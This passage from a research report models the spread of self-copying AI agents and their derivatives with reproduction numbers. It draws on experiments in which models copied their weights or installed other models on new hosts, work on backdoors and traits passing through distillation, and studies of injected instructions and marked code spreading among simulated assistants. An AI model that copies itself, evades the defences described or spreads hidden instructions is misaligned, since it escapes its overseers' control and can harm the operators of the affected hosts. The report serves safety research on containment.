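| Protect randomly chosen hosts completely | 17% of hosts |
| Prevent launches on new hosts | 17% of global births |
| Limit the number of later instances on each host | 22% of local births |
| Block randomly chosen processes | 9.8% of processes |

Defenders need to block a smaller percentage of processes than of any other target, but this isn't necessarily the least work. In this example, a thousand unprotected hosts would run about 4,000 processes, so defenders would have to block about 390 processes or protect 167 hosts. Which is easier depends on how much work it takes to identify a harmful process compared with securing a machine.

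A limit on subagents can stop population growth only if the instances that arrive on new hosts do not spread fast enough to sustain it on their own. If instances average more than one global birth each, the population can grow even when each host runs a single instance.

Defenders who stop processes also have to consider whether the harness will replace them. Claude Code's limit of 20 applies to subagents running at the same time, so when one stops, the main agent can start another. Some harnesses also retry automatically, as Anthropic's workflow software does after a stall. If a defence had an independent 10 per cent chance of blocking each attempt, and the harness made up to six attempts, the defence would stop the task only once in a million times.

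In the household model, a vaccinated person stays protected and nobody takes their place. Protecting a host is closer to vaccination than stopping a process is, provided the protection lasts. Wiping a host also removes any dormant copies stored there, which stopping a process does not do.

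## Fine-tuned and distilled models as offspring

Copies and forks have the same weights as their parent. Developers also use existing models to make new ones with different weights, and it is less clear whether these count as offspring. The decision can change R a lot, because a new model may spread at quite a different rate from the one it came from.

### How developers make one model from another

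Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights through further training, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete file that works without the original. Continued pretraining is similar but uses much more text.

An adapter is a small add-on file that holds only the changes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Training leaves a matrix of the base model's weights, W₀, as it was and learns two much narrower matrices, B and A. The adapted model then uses

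W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where the rank r sets the width of B and A, and α controls the strength of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together contain about 66,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter is useless without its base, like a list of corrections without the book. But on a host that already stores the base, a tiny download is enough to produce a new derivative.

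Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging the corresponding weights. This normally works only if the models have the same internal structure, so the parents are often fine-tuned versions of one base model.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. These outputs may be text or the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The process doesn't copy any weights. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. She adds that distillation can't take a whole model, as stealing a weight file can. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building a different model.

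Derivatives are too common to ignore. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of model downloads from Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models with continued pretraining and 4 per cent to quantised ones. About 7 per cent of downloads were of models with two or more rounds of derivation.

### Three tests of descent

One model can descend from another in several senses. Under the weights test, the new model is offspring if its weights started out as the parent's weights. This is a looser version of Griesemer's requirement that offspring contain material from their parents, which would exclude every copied file if taken literally. Under the trait test, the new model is offspring if it shares the trait that the modeller cares about, such as the ability to set up further copies. Under the causal test, it is offspring if it would not exist, or would not have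 that trait, without the parent.

| New model | Weights test | Trait test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full fine-tune | Passes | Depends on the training | Passes |
| Adapter | Passes only when combined with its base | Depends on the training | Passes |
| Merge | Passes for every parent | May pass for one parent and fail for another | Usually passes for every parent |
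| Distilled model | Fails | Sometimes passes | Passes if the teacher's outputs made a difference |

The weights test can be too broad, since a fine-tuned model passes it even after training has removed everything that made the parent worth tracking. It can also be too narrow, since a distilled model fails it even if it has acquired a dangerous skill from its teacher. Its main advantage is that investigators can often apply it by comparing files, without running either model.

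The trait test can wrongly classify one model as another's offspring, because two companies that train on much the same web text may independently produce similar models.

The causal test is too broad. Engineers, chips and training text are all necessary for a new model, so they would all count as its parents, and any model trained on web pages that ChatGPT helped to write would count as ChatGPT's offspring. The test can also exclude too much, because a student model doesn't strictly depend on its teacher if the developer could have used another teacher with the same result.

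For a model of spread, it makes most sense to combine two of the tests and count a new model as offspring if it has the relevant trait and has it because of the parent. This excludes a fine-tuned model that can no longer copy itself and includes a distilled model that learned from its teacher how to copy itself. The weights test is more useful for finding where a stolen model has ended up.

Adapters need extra care under any of these tests because they only work with their base model. If people delete every copy of the base, all of its adapters stop working, even if thousands of their files survive. An adapter on a host without the base is therefore more like a partial download than a dormant copy.

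### Family trees on Hugging Face

Publishers on Hugging Face can label a model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge of another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these labels to build family trees from records of 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives across five generations. The base model has 18 children, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own when the researchers collected their data.

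Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are by comparing the terms in their metadata, such as licence, languages and task. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than to the parent. If the changes were random, siblings would be less similar to each other than to their parent, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent. The changes must therefore tend to go in the same direction. For example, 23 per cent of children had a different task label from their parent, and 95 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks.

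This makes similarity alone an unreliable way to identify parents, since the closest match may well be a sibling. The comparison is also limited because it uses metadata rather than behaviour. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that fills in the same labels automatically.

The counts in the study also give a very rough reproduction number for fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 pairs of a parent and its fine-tuned child, and 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child. Each fine-tune has only one parent in these trees, so 40,922 of the 191,072 fine-tunes were made from other fine-tunes. The average fine-tune therefore had 40,922/191,072 = 0.21 fine-tuned children.

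The lifetime figure must be higher, because the newest models had had little time to leave offspring and many publishers don't record a parent. But it would have to be almost five times as high to reach 1. Most recorded fine-tunes come straight from a base model, and companies release base models for their own reasons. A few lines of descent are much longer, with some reaching nearly 40 generations.

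### Traits that pass without weights

We can't tell from a family tree whether a child model has a trait because of its parent. That requires comparing the child with a control, a model that had the same training without that parent, as experiments on subliminal learning do.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out their procedure:

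1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example with an instruction to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a series of numbers.
3. A student model trains on the requests and responses.
4. Researchers ask the student about the trait, for instance by asking for its favourite animal.

After training on the number data, the student often names the teacher's animal more than it did before, even though the word did not appear in that data. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23 to 38 per cent of the number data for incorrect format, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

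In those experiments, the trait passed only if teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective. On this account, the trait can pass because the models shared weights earlier, even though distillation itself transfers none.

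In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which kinds of relatedness matter. They used small models with public training histories, mainly Pythia-160M. Their control students trained on numbers from a model without a preference for the target animal. They counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
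|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares were far above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary for transfer. They do make it much larger, since the typical gain was 35 percentage points within one model and one to three points between models with different starting weights. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models tended to follow long training that made the student worse at language in general.

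When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, it acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher. Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA that disappears under full fine-tuning. They also find that it depends heavily on context. One of their Qwen students mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the standing instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without it. The model's original rate was 8.9 per cent. Tang and colleagues did get transfer under full fine-tuning, so LoRA cannot be essential, though they showed this only in Pythia-160M. The dependence on context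 looks more robust, because Vo and colleagues also found it.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites Draganov and colleagues, who found that the effect extends even to backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), which can pass between model families and survive filtering and paraphrasing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual animal tests cannot show whether the student acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of the animal.

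None of these experiments tested whether a student can inherit the ability to set up copies of itself. Setting up a copy takes a long series of skilled steps, so the ability would presumably be much harder to pass on through lists of numbers than a preference for owls. Ordinary distillation, where the student trains on examples of the skill itself, is a more likely route.

### Distillation by companies

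Companies already distil each other's models on a large scale. A September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The advisory alleges that Moonshot AI distilled 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

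Developers chose the teachers, paid for access and trained the new models, so these students aren't evidence that Claude or GPT is spreading by itself. The number of students depends on how many companies want to train them and can afford to. If twice as many instances of Claude were running, we would have no reason to expect twice as many students. Births that don't depend on the size of the population are imports, like launches from a public download, and shouldn't count towards its R.

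Autonomous distillation would differ because an agent would have to collect the training data, obtain the computing power, train the student and launch it. Twice as many such agents would produce about twice as many students, at least while computing power was plentiful, so R would have its usual meaning. The time needed for training would make generations slow. Air and colleagues mention distillation as one way a capable system might reduce the hardware its copies need.

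Sources disagree about how much of the student models' capability comes from their teachers. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner, writing five months earlier, thought it unlikely to be the main reason those companies keep up, and said that public information left its importance unclear. This disagreement affects the causal test, because if Kimi K3 would have been nearly as good without any American teacher, crediting it to Claude would be misleading.

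The Next Web reports that the advisory also suggests AI companies subtly alter the outputs they give to suspected distillers. This would reduce what each student model inherits, though it might not reduce the number of students. A model of spread therefore needs to track the number of offspring and their traits.

### Types and the matrix of expected offspring

A type is a class of units with the same expected offspring. No two fine-tunes are exactly alike, so in practice a modeller has to group them. One sensible division, based on the family trees, is to separate fine-tunes from adapters and quantised models. Laufer and colleagues left adapters and quantised models out of their analysis of inheritance because these are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring of their own.

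In an invented example, a base model leaves 0.7 exact copies and 0.2 derivatives on average, and each derivative leaves 1.1 derivatives of its own kind. We can arrange these numbers in a next-generation matrix with a column for each type of parent and a row for each type of child:

| | Base parent | Derivative parent |
|---|---|---|
| Base children | 0.7 | 0 |
| Derivative children | 0.2 | 1.1 |

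R is the dominant eigenvalue of this matrix. Derivatives never produce base models here, so one off-diagonal entry is 0 and the eigenvalues are the two diagonal entries, 0.7 and 1.1. R is therefore the larger of the two, 1.1.

A modeller who counts only exact copies gets 0.7 and expects the population to die out. Counting all of the base model's children gives 0.9, which is also below 1. The mistake becomes visible only after several generations. If we start with 100 base models, the expected numbers are:

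| Generation | Base models | Derivatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| 2 | 49 | 36 | 85 |
| 3 | 34 | 49 | 84 |
| 5 | 17 | 72 | 89 |
| 10 | 3 | 128 | 131 |

The total falls for three generations before it starts to rise. Somebody who stopped observing at generation 3 would have seen nothing but decline.

The figure of 0.2 does not affect R, provided it is above zero. If base models left only 0.002 derivatives each, R would still be 1.1, but there would be a hundredth as many derivatives in each generation, and they would need about 48 more generations to reach a given number. Growth would still be possible, but it would be unlikely from any one founder. A base model and all its exact copies would produce an average of 0.002/(1 − 0.7) = 0.0067 derivatives, so at most about one founder in 150 would ever have any.

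### Traits that only some offspring inherit

Let h be the probability that a derivative inherits a trait from a parent that has it. If a parent with the trait leaves *c* exact copies and *d* derivatives, and exact copies always inherit the trait, then the reproduction number for the trait is

R = c + hd.

If c = 0.7 and d = 0.5 (invented values), the trait can spread only if h is above 0.6. R is 0.9 at h = 0.4 and 1.1 at h = 0.8.

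If the trait is the ability to copy itself, models without it leave no offspring, and this R describes the whole population. Other traits are passed on without affecting how many offspring a model leaves. If models with and without a preference for owls all leave 1.2 offspring, and h is 0.8, then the population grows by 20 per cent per generation, but the number of owl-preferring models grows by only 10 per cent, so their share of the population falls.

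The experiment by Vo and colleagues is the most useful evidence on how h changes over many generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each one's number sequences. They repeated this training to produce three lines of ten generations. The fine-tuned copies mentioned owls in every answer to a question about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the original model didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers.

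Whether this means a high or low h depends on how we define the trait. If a model has the trait whenever it mentions owls more than the original did, all three lines still had it after ten generations, which suggests an h close to 1. If it must mention owls in at least half of its answers, all three lines had lost the trait by then.

These lines are also more favourable than a random sample. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three because an unusually large share of the teacher's responses passed the numbers-only filter. This share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. In another line, where the teacher answered mostly in words, the trait never reached the first student.

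A model can also have a trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet a measurement of their internal activity still pointed in the teachers' direction on every question. A tester who ran the models only without that prompt would have put h at zero. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a model that never shows the trait could still pass it on, as an infected person without symptoms sometimes can.

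The shares that Tang and colleagues report, such as 97 per cent within one model and 14 per cent across architectures, are good evidence that h depends on how closely parent and child are related. They are poor estimates of h itself, because they come from trying many training settings and a student could qualify with a gain of only a point or two.

Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model are better teachers than students, or the reverse. Across stages of a model's training, the strength of transfer was roughly a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor. If expected offspring followed the same rule, R would be the sum, over all types, of each type's teacher factor times its student factor. For example, if type A has a teacher factor of 2 and a student factor of 0.1, and type B has 0.1 and 2 (invented values), each A parent leaves 2 × 2 = 4 offspring of type B. But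 R is only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because the B offspring are poor teachers.

Students may also inherit a trait slightly different from their teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures this with a "trait-transfer matrix". For example, a teacher instructed to prefer emerald might make its student more likely to name a related colour. The matrix is laid out like the matrix of types, but its entries are changes in the student's answers rather than numbers of offspring, so its dominant eigenvalue would not be a reproduction number.

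### Dividing the credit among several parents

Merged models have at least two parents, and a distilled model can have many teachers. If every parent gets full credit for each offspring, R is too high. Suppose a population of ten models produces eight merged models, each with two parents, and people then delete the original ten. The population has shrunk from ten to eight. Full credit gives 16 births among ten parents, so R is 1.6. With half credit for each parent, there are 8 births and R is 0.8, which matches the change in population. In the case of Moonshot AI, full credit would count two new models as at least 18 births.

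The shares for each child therefore have to add up to 1. The simplest choice is to give each parent an equal share. A modeller can also follow only one line of descent, as Galton did when he counted sons, or give the credit to the parent that supplied a trait of interest. For example, if only one parent of a merged model could copy itself, and the merged model can too, that parent should probably get all the credit.

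The Shapley value, a method from economics, can divide credit for a child's trait among its parents. Each parent's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parents could have joined. If either of two teachers would have been enough to produce the trait, each adds the trait when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets half. Leaving out one parent at a time and retraining would instead give both a share of zero, because the child would have the trait whichever one is left out. With 18 teachers, calculating the Shapley value would need an impractical number of training runs, so equal shares or shares of the training data would have to do.

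Merging also breaks R's assumption that a model's expected number of offspring is constant, because a model that needs a partner leaves more offspring when suitable partners are common. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivation, so this is a small problem for now.

### When an agent installs a different model

An agent can also produce offspring that run on another model's weights. In experiments by Air and colleagues, the Claude and GPT models did this by installing Qwen3.5-122B. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen in 29 of 36 runs, while Qwen installed itself in 9 of 47.

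Which model counts as the parent depends on the test of descent. Under the weights test, the new replica descends from the Qwen file on the first machine. Under the causal test, it is Claude's offspring, because it would not be running if Claude had not installed it. In a count of running instances, it is best described as Claude's child of another type.

With five attempts each (an invented number), Claude leaves 5 × 29/36 = 4.0 offspring, all of them Qwen. Each Qwen replica leaves 5 × 9/47 = 0.96. The matrix is:

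| | Claude parent | Qwen parent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude children | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen children | 4.03 | 0.96 |

R is 0.96, not 4.0. Claude's success rate affects only the first generation, because Claude never produces another Claude. The four replicas leave an average of 3.9 offspring between them, those leave 3.7 on average, and the cascade slowly dies out.

The founder still has a large effect on the size of the cascade. The expected number of descendants is the founder's number of offspring divided by 1 − R. When R is near 1, small changes in R change this total a lot, so the table below also shows the total for an R of 0.44, the earlier estimate from Qwen's second hop.

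| Founder | Successful runs | Offspring in five attempts | Total descendants if R = 0.96 | Total descendants if R = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 4.03 | 95 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 1.67 | 39 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 0.81 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 0.28 | 7 | 0.5 |

The estimate of 0.96 is too uncertain to show that R is below 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 9 successes in 47 runs is about 10 to 33 per cent, which corresponds to an R between 0.5 and 1.6. If R is above 1, the founder also matters because a cascade that starts with four replicas is more likely to survive than one that starts with a single replica.

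The choice of unit also matters for Claude Opus 4.5. It transferred weights 32 times in 37 runs, but only 6 of the resulting replicas answered. At those rates, five attempts would leave 4.3 weight files but only 0.81 running replicas. Opus 4.6 would leave 4.9 files and 4.0 running replicas, so the two models are close when counting files, but Opus 4.6 would leave about five times as many running replicas.

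Whether a cascade keeps growing can depend more on the model an agent installs than on the agent itself. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 16 of 48 runs, which gives an R of 1.67 if each copy makes five attempts. If Claude installed Qwen3.6-27B, and the replicas copied themselves as often as in those runs, the cascade could keep growing after Anthropic had cut off Claude's access. Air and colleagues did not test this combination, and they deliberately used easy targets.

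## Estimating reproduction numbers and generation times from records of copying

A reproduction number gives the size of the next generation but not how soon it arrives. To forecast growth, a modeller also needs the generation time, which is the time from a unit's birth to the birth of one of its offspring. Modellers usually have to estimate both from records of when each unit appeared and which parent it came from.

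### One log, four answers

Here is an invented log:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Agent A starts |
| 1 | A copies its weight file to a first host |
| 2 | A copies the file to a second host; B launches from the first copy |
| 3 | A copies the file to a third host, where it never runs; B forks four subagents |
| 6 | C launches from the second copy |
| 20 | D, a fine-tuned version of C, launches |

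The number of offspring and the generation time both depend on which events count as births:

| Births counted | Parent | Offspring | Days from the parent's birth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | A | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Launched copies | A | 2 | 2, 6 | 4 |
| Forked processes | B | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | C | 1 | 14 | 14 |

D launched on day 20 and its parent, C, launched on day 6, so D's interval is 14 days. Pooling different kinds of birth would give a misleading mean. B's four forks took one day each and C's derivative took 14 days, so their mean interval is 3.6 days.

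### Averaging over a finished tree

A is only one unit, so it might seem safer to average over every unit in the log. But in a finished family tree, that average depends only on the size of the tree. Every unit except the founder is the offspring of exactly one other unit, so *n* units have *n* − 1 offspring between them, and the mean is

(*n* − 1)/*n*.

The mean number of offspring per unit in the tree is below 1 however fast the population grew. A, B, C and D have three offspring between them, a mean of 0.75. Including the four subagents gives seven offspring among eight units, a mean of 0.875, which is closer to 1 only because the tree is larger.

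Suppose every copy makes two more, so that successive generations contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies, and defenders then delete all 15 at once. R was 2 until the deletion, but the mean number of offspring per copy is 14/15, or 0.93. Including the last eight copies lowers the mean because they count as having no offspring, although they were deleted before they could reproduce. Without them, there are 14 offspring among seven parents, and the mean is 2.

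Epidemiologists have the same problem. Taube, Miller and Drake (2022) collected 382 trees of who infected whom in *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*. They point out that R over a complete, finished tree is necessarily below 1. They split 39 of the larger trees into an earlier and a later half, leaving out the last generation. R was above 1 in the earlier half of all but three trees, and below 1 in the later half of every tree. Control measures could explain the fall, but so could less thorough tracing of later cases.

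Taube and colleagues repeated their calculations without the cases that infected nobody, assuming that the records had missed those cases' offspring. This is the opposite extreme, because every remaining case has at least one offspring and the estimate of R cannot be below 1. In the invented log, this method would exclude B from the count of launches, even if B ran for months and never launched a copy. It is better to average over all units that had enough time to reproduce, whether or not they did.

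A complete set of finished trees is much more informative than a single one, provided R is below 1. If ten founders produce seven trees of one unit, two trees of two and one tree of four, the 15 units have five offspring between them, so the estimate of R is 0.33. The largest tree alone would give 0.75. In general, the estimate is 1 minus the reciprocal of the mean tree size.

Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, show that tree sizes alone give the same estimate of R as a full record of who infected whom. This would be useful for AI agents, since it is easier to count copies than to identify each one's parent. But the method requires knowing how many founders there were. They estimated an R of 0.30 from monkeypox data in which 125 clusters of cases contained 22 founders beyond the first in each. Treating each cluster as a single tree would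 have given about 0.40.

### From R to the growth rate

The growth rate, r, connects R to calendar time. Let B(t) be the number of births per day at time t. As in the integral for R, a newborn unit can expect to produce b(a)F(a) offspring per day at age a, allowing for the chance that it has already stopped. Today's births come from parents born on all earlier dates, so

B(t) = ∫ B(t − a) b(a) F(a) da.

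If the population grows exponentially, the number of births per day was smaller *a* days ago by a factor of e^(−ra). Replacing B(t − a) with B(t)e^(−ra) and dividing both sides by B(t) gives the Lotka–Euler equation,

1 = ∫ e^(−ra) b(a) F(a) da.

The total of b(a)F(a) over all ages is R. Dividing b(a)F(a) by R therefore leaves g(a), the distribution of generation times, and the equation becomes

1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da.

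The integral on the right is the moment generating function M of g, evaluated at −r, so the result is usually written as R = 1/M(−r). This derivation comes from Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*.

If every generation takes exactly the same time T, the formula reduces to

R = e^(rT).

If units produce offspring at a constant rate until they stop at random, generation times follow an exponential distribution, and the formula becomes R = 1 + rT. This can give a very different answer from the formula for a fixed interval. Hepatitis C cases grew at a rate of about 0.096 per year, with a mean generation time of about 20 years. R is then 6.8 with a fixed interval and 2.9 with an exponential distribution.

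Wallinga and Lipsitch prove that e^(rT) is the largest value R can take for a given growth rate r and mean generation time T. Intuitively, if half the offspring arrive early and half arrive late, the early ones start reproducing sooner, and their extra descendants outnumber those lost to the delay in the other half. A population whose generation times vary therefore needs a smaller R to grow at the same rate.

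The difference is small if intervals do not vary much. For influenza in 1918, with a growth rate of 0.20 per day and a mean interval of 2.85 days, the upper limit for R is 1.77. A histogram of observed intervals gives 1.73, and the exponential distribution gives 1.57. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is less than 5 per cent too high if the standard deviation of the intervals is below 46 per cent of the population's doubling time. Dormant weight files could easily push the standard deviation above that threshold, since people might launch some within an hour and others after a year.

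*Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula for the cases in between, which we can write as R = (1 + rT/k)^k, where k is the shape parameter of a gamma distribution. R equals 1 + rT when k is 1 and approaches e^(rT) as k grows.

The general equation also shows why the choice of what counts as a birth changes R without changing growth. The dividing cell with p = 0.6 had an R of 1.2 if both daughters were newborn and 1.5 if the mother persisted. In the first case, every generation takes one cycle, so the population grows by 20 per cent per cycle. In the second, the daughters arrive after 2.5 cycles on average. Putting the full distribution of these intervals into the equation also gives 20 per cent. Using only the mean in the fixed-interval formula would give about 18 per cent.

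For the log, suppose every launched copy follows A's record, launching one copy at age 2 days and another at age 6 days. The equation is then 1 = e^(−2r) + e^(−6r), which gives an r of about 0.191 per day and a doubling time of 3.6 days. The fixed-interval formula, with an R of 2 and a mean of 4 days, gives a doubling time of 4 days, which is close enough for most purposes.

### Pairing R with the wrong generation time

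It is far worse to combine an R for one unit with a generation time for another. This is easy to do when one team measures how many copies an agent makes and another measures how long it takes to make them. With the figures for files and launches in the log, and fixed intervals, the forecasts for day 20 are:

| R | Generation time | Generations by day 20 | Size of the newest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
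| 2 (launches) | 4 days (launches) | 5 | 32 |
| 3 (files) | 4 days (launches) | 5 | 243 |
| 2 (launches) | 2 days (files) | 10 | 1,024 |
| 3 (files) | 2 days (files) | 10 | 59,049 |

The last row uses files for both numbers, yet its forecast is the worst because A's file is atypical. It was already running on day 0, whereas its copies had to wait to be launched, and one of them never ran.

To get the figures for a typical file, we follow the cycle from one new file to the next. Suppose again that every launched copy behaves like A. Two in three files eventually run, and each of those leads to three new files, so R is 2. The files that run are launched after 1 or 4 days, 2.5 on average. The instance then takes 1 or 2 days, 1.5 on average, to make another file that will run. The whole cycle averages 4 days, the same as for launches, and the forecast is again 32.

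Modellers can also count generations differently without error, as long as they change R and the generation time together. In the test by Air and colleagues, a model copied itself across four machines in three hops, which took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. If each replica had made two copies instead of one (an invented figure), R would be 2 and the generation time 54 minutes. A modeller who counted only every second hop as a generation would get an R of 4 and a generation time of 107 minutes. The population doubles every 54 minutes either way. The values of 6 and √6 for malaria are related in the same way.

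Someone who combined the R of 4 with the 54 minutes would expect 64 new replicas after three hops instead of 8.

The 54-minute figure comes from one chain in which every hop succeeded. It is probably too short for a realistic forecast, because failed attempts also take time. If one attempt in ten succeeded, and failures took as long as successes, an agent would need nine hours on average to produce its first replica.

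This chain is also an example of an unfinished record. Its four agents have three offspring between them, a mean of 0.75, but the last agent was still working when the researchers ended the test.

### Instructions that spread among simulated assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) reported unusually complete estimates for something that spreads between AI systems. The researchers simulated groups of 30 personal assistants that read and write documents for their users. They put a set of instructions in three starting documents and recorded which assistants took up the instructions and passed them on. They tested each of four models in three simulated groups, for 12 runs in total.

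In this study, only a piece of text reproduces. No weights move, no new instances start, and each group has 30 assistants throughout. Under Crawley and Tanaka's rule, there were no births. An assistant that takes up the text corresponds to an infected person, so R is the number of further assistants to which one affected assistant passes the text. This R can't be compared with an R for copies of a model.

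| Model | R, affected by step 15 | R, affected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k | Median interval in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 10 |

The dispersion parameter, k (unrelated to the k in the gamma formula), describes how unevenly offspring are distributed among parents. In the usual model, the variance in the number of offspring is R + R²/k, so a small k means that a few units produce most of the offspring. The k values for Kimi and DeepSeek are about as low as those for diseases known for superspreading. Across all the runs, 53 per cent of affected assistants passed the text to nobody, and the most prolific 20 per cent accounted for 69 per cent of transmissions. For Luna, no assistant passed it to more than three others.

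The early values of R are based on only 19 to 30 assistants per model. One Kimi assistant passed the text to 19 others. Without that assistant, Kimi's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.12, so the apparent difference between Kimi and the other models may well be due to chance.

R fell below 1 later in the runs mainly because few unaffected assistants were left. The late values are also too low because assistants affected near the end had little time to pass anything on, so *Share-Borne AI Virus* does not report R for assistants affected after step 30.

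These numbers cannot be converted into a growth rate in the usual way. The early R for all models together was 1.66, so with a fixed interval of 10 steps, the number of affected assistants would double about every 14 steps. Instead, it grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, because a group of 30 is too small for exponential growth to last. The interval also depends mostly on how often the simulation gave each assistant a turn, and a step does not correspond to any particular length of real time.

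### Counting documents instead of assistants

The text passes from an assistant to a document and then to another assistant, so a modeller could also treat documents as the parents. This would change the distribution of offspring considerably. In one run, a document written at step 5 passed the text directly to 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Later transmissions from those assistants brought the total to 22 of the 30 affected assistants.

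An assistant that reaches 14 others through one document has 14 offspring if only assistants count. If documents count too, it has one offspring, the document, which has 14 of its own. An assistant that reaches 14 others through 14 separate documents has 14 offspring under either count, so only the count that includes documents distinguishes the two assistants. The difference matters to a defender, who could prevent all 14 transmissions in the first case by removing one document.

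The generation time changes as well. The median time from when an affected document was written to when it affected a reader was 3 steps, compared with about 10 steps from one assistant to the next. Combining the assistants' R of 1.66 with the documents' generation time of 3 steps would give a doubling time of about 4 steps instead of 14.

Documents also act as dormant copies. In one run, the descendants of one starting document stopped increasing for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants, because documents carrying the text were still circulating.

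### Founders that differ from their descendants

A founder often reproduces under different conditions from its descendants, as A did in the log. Vegvari and colleagues advise epidemiologists to leave the first infected person out of an estimate of R, since that person is often atypical. The problem is worse in experiments on AI systems, because researchers choose the founder and where to put it.

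Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, tested this directly with coding agents that write small software tools and store them in a library, where the agents later consult them as examples. They placed eight tools containing a marked piece of code in the library and counted how many new tools reproduced it. Here too, no model is copied. The unit is a tool that contains the code, the eight original tools are founders, and the tools that agents write from them are descendants.

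The researchers predicted R by multiplying three numbers: how often an agent copied the code after seeing a founder, how many tasks per round would bring up a given new tool, and what share of new tools the library kept. They then removed the founders and followed the library for five rounds.

| Model | R predicted from founders | Observed growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 |
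| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 |

All six predictions were above 1, but the affected share grew in only two of the models. Wu and colleagues could measure how often agents copied both founders and descendants in four of the models. In those four, agents copied descendants between 1.01 and 1.44 times as often as founders, which is evidence against explaining the mismatch by a lower copying rate for descendants.

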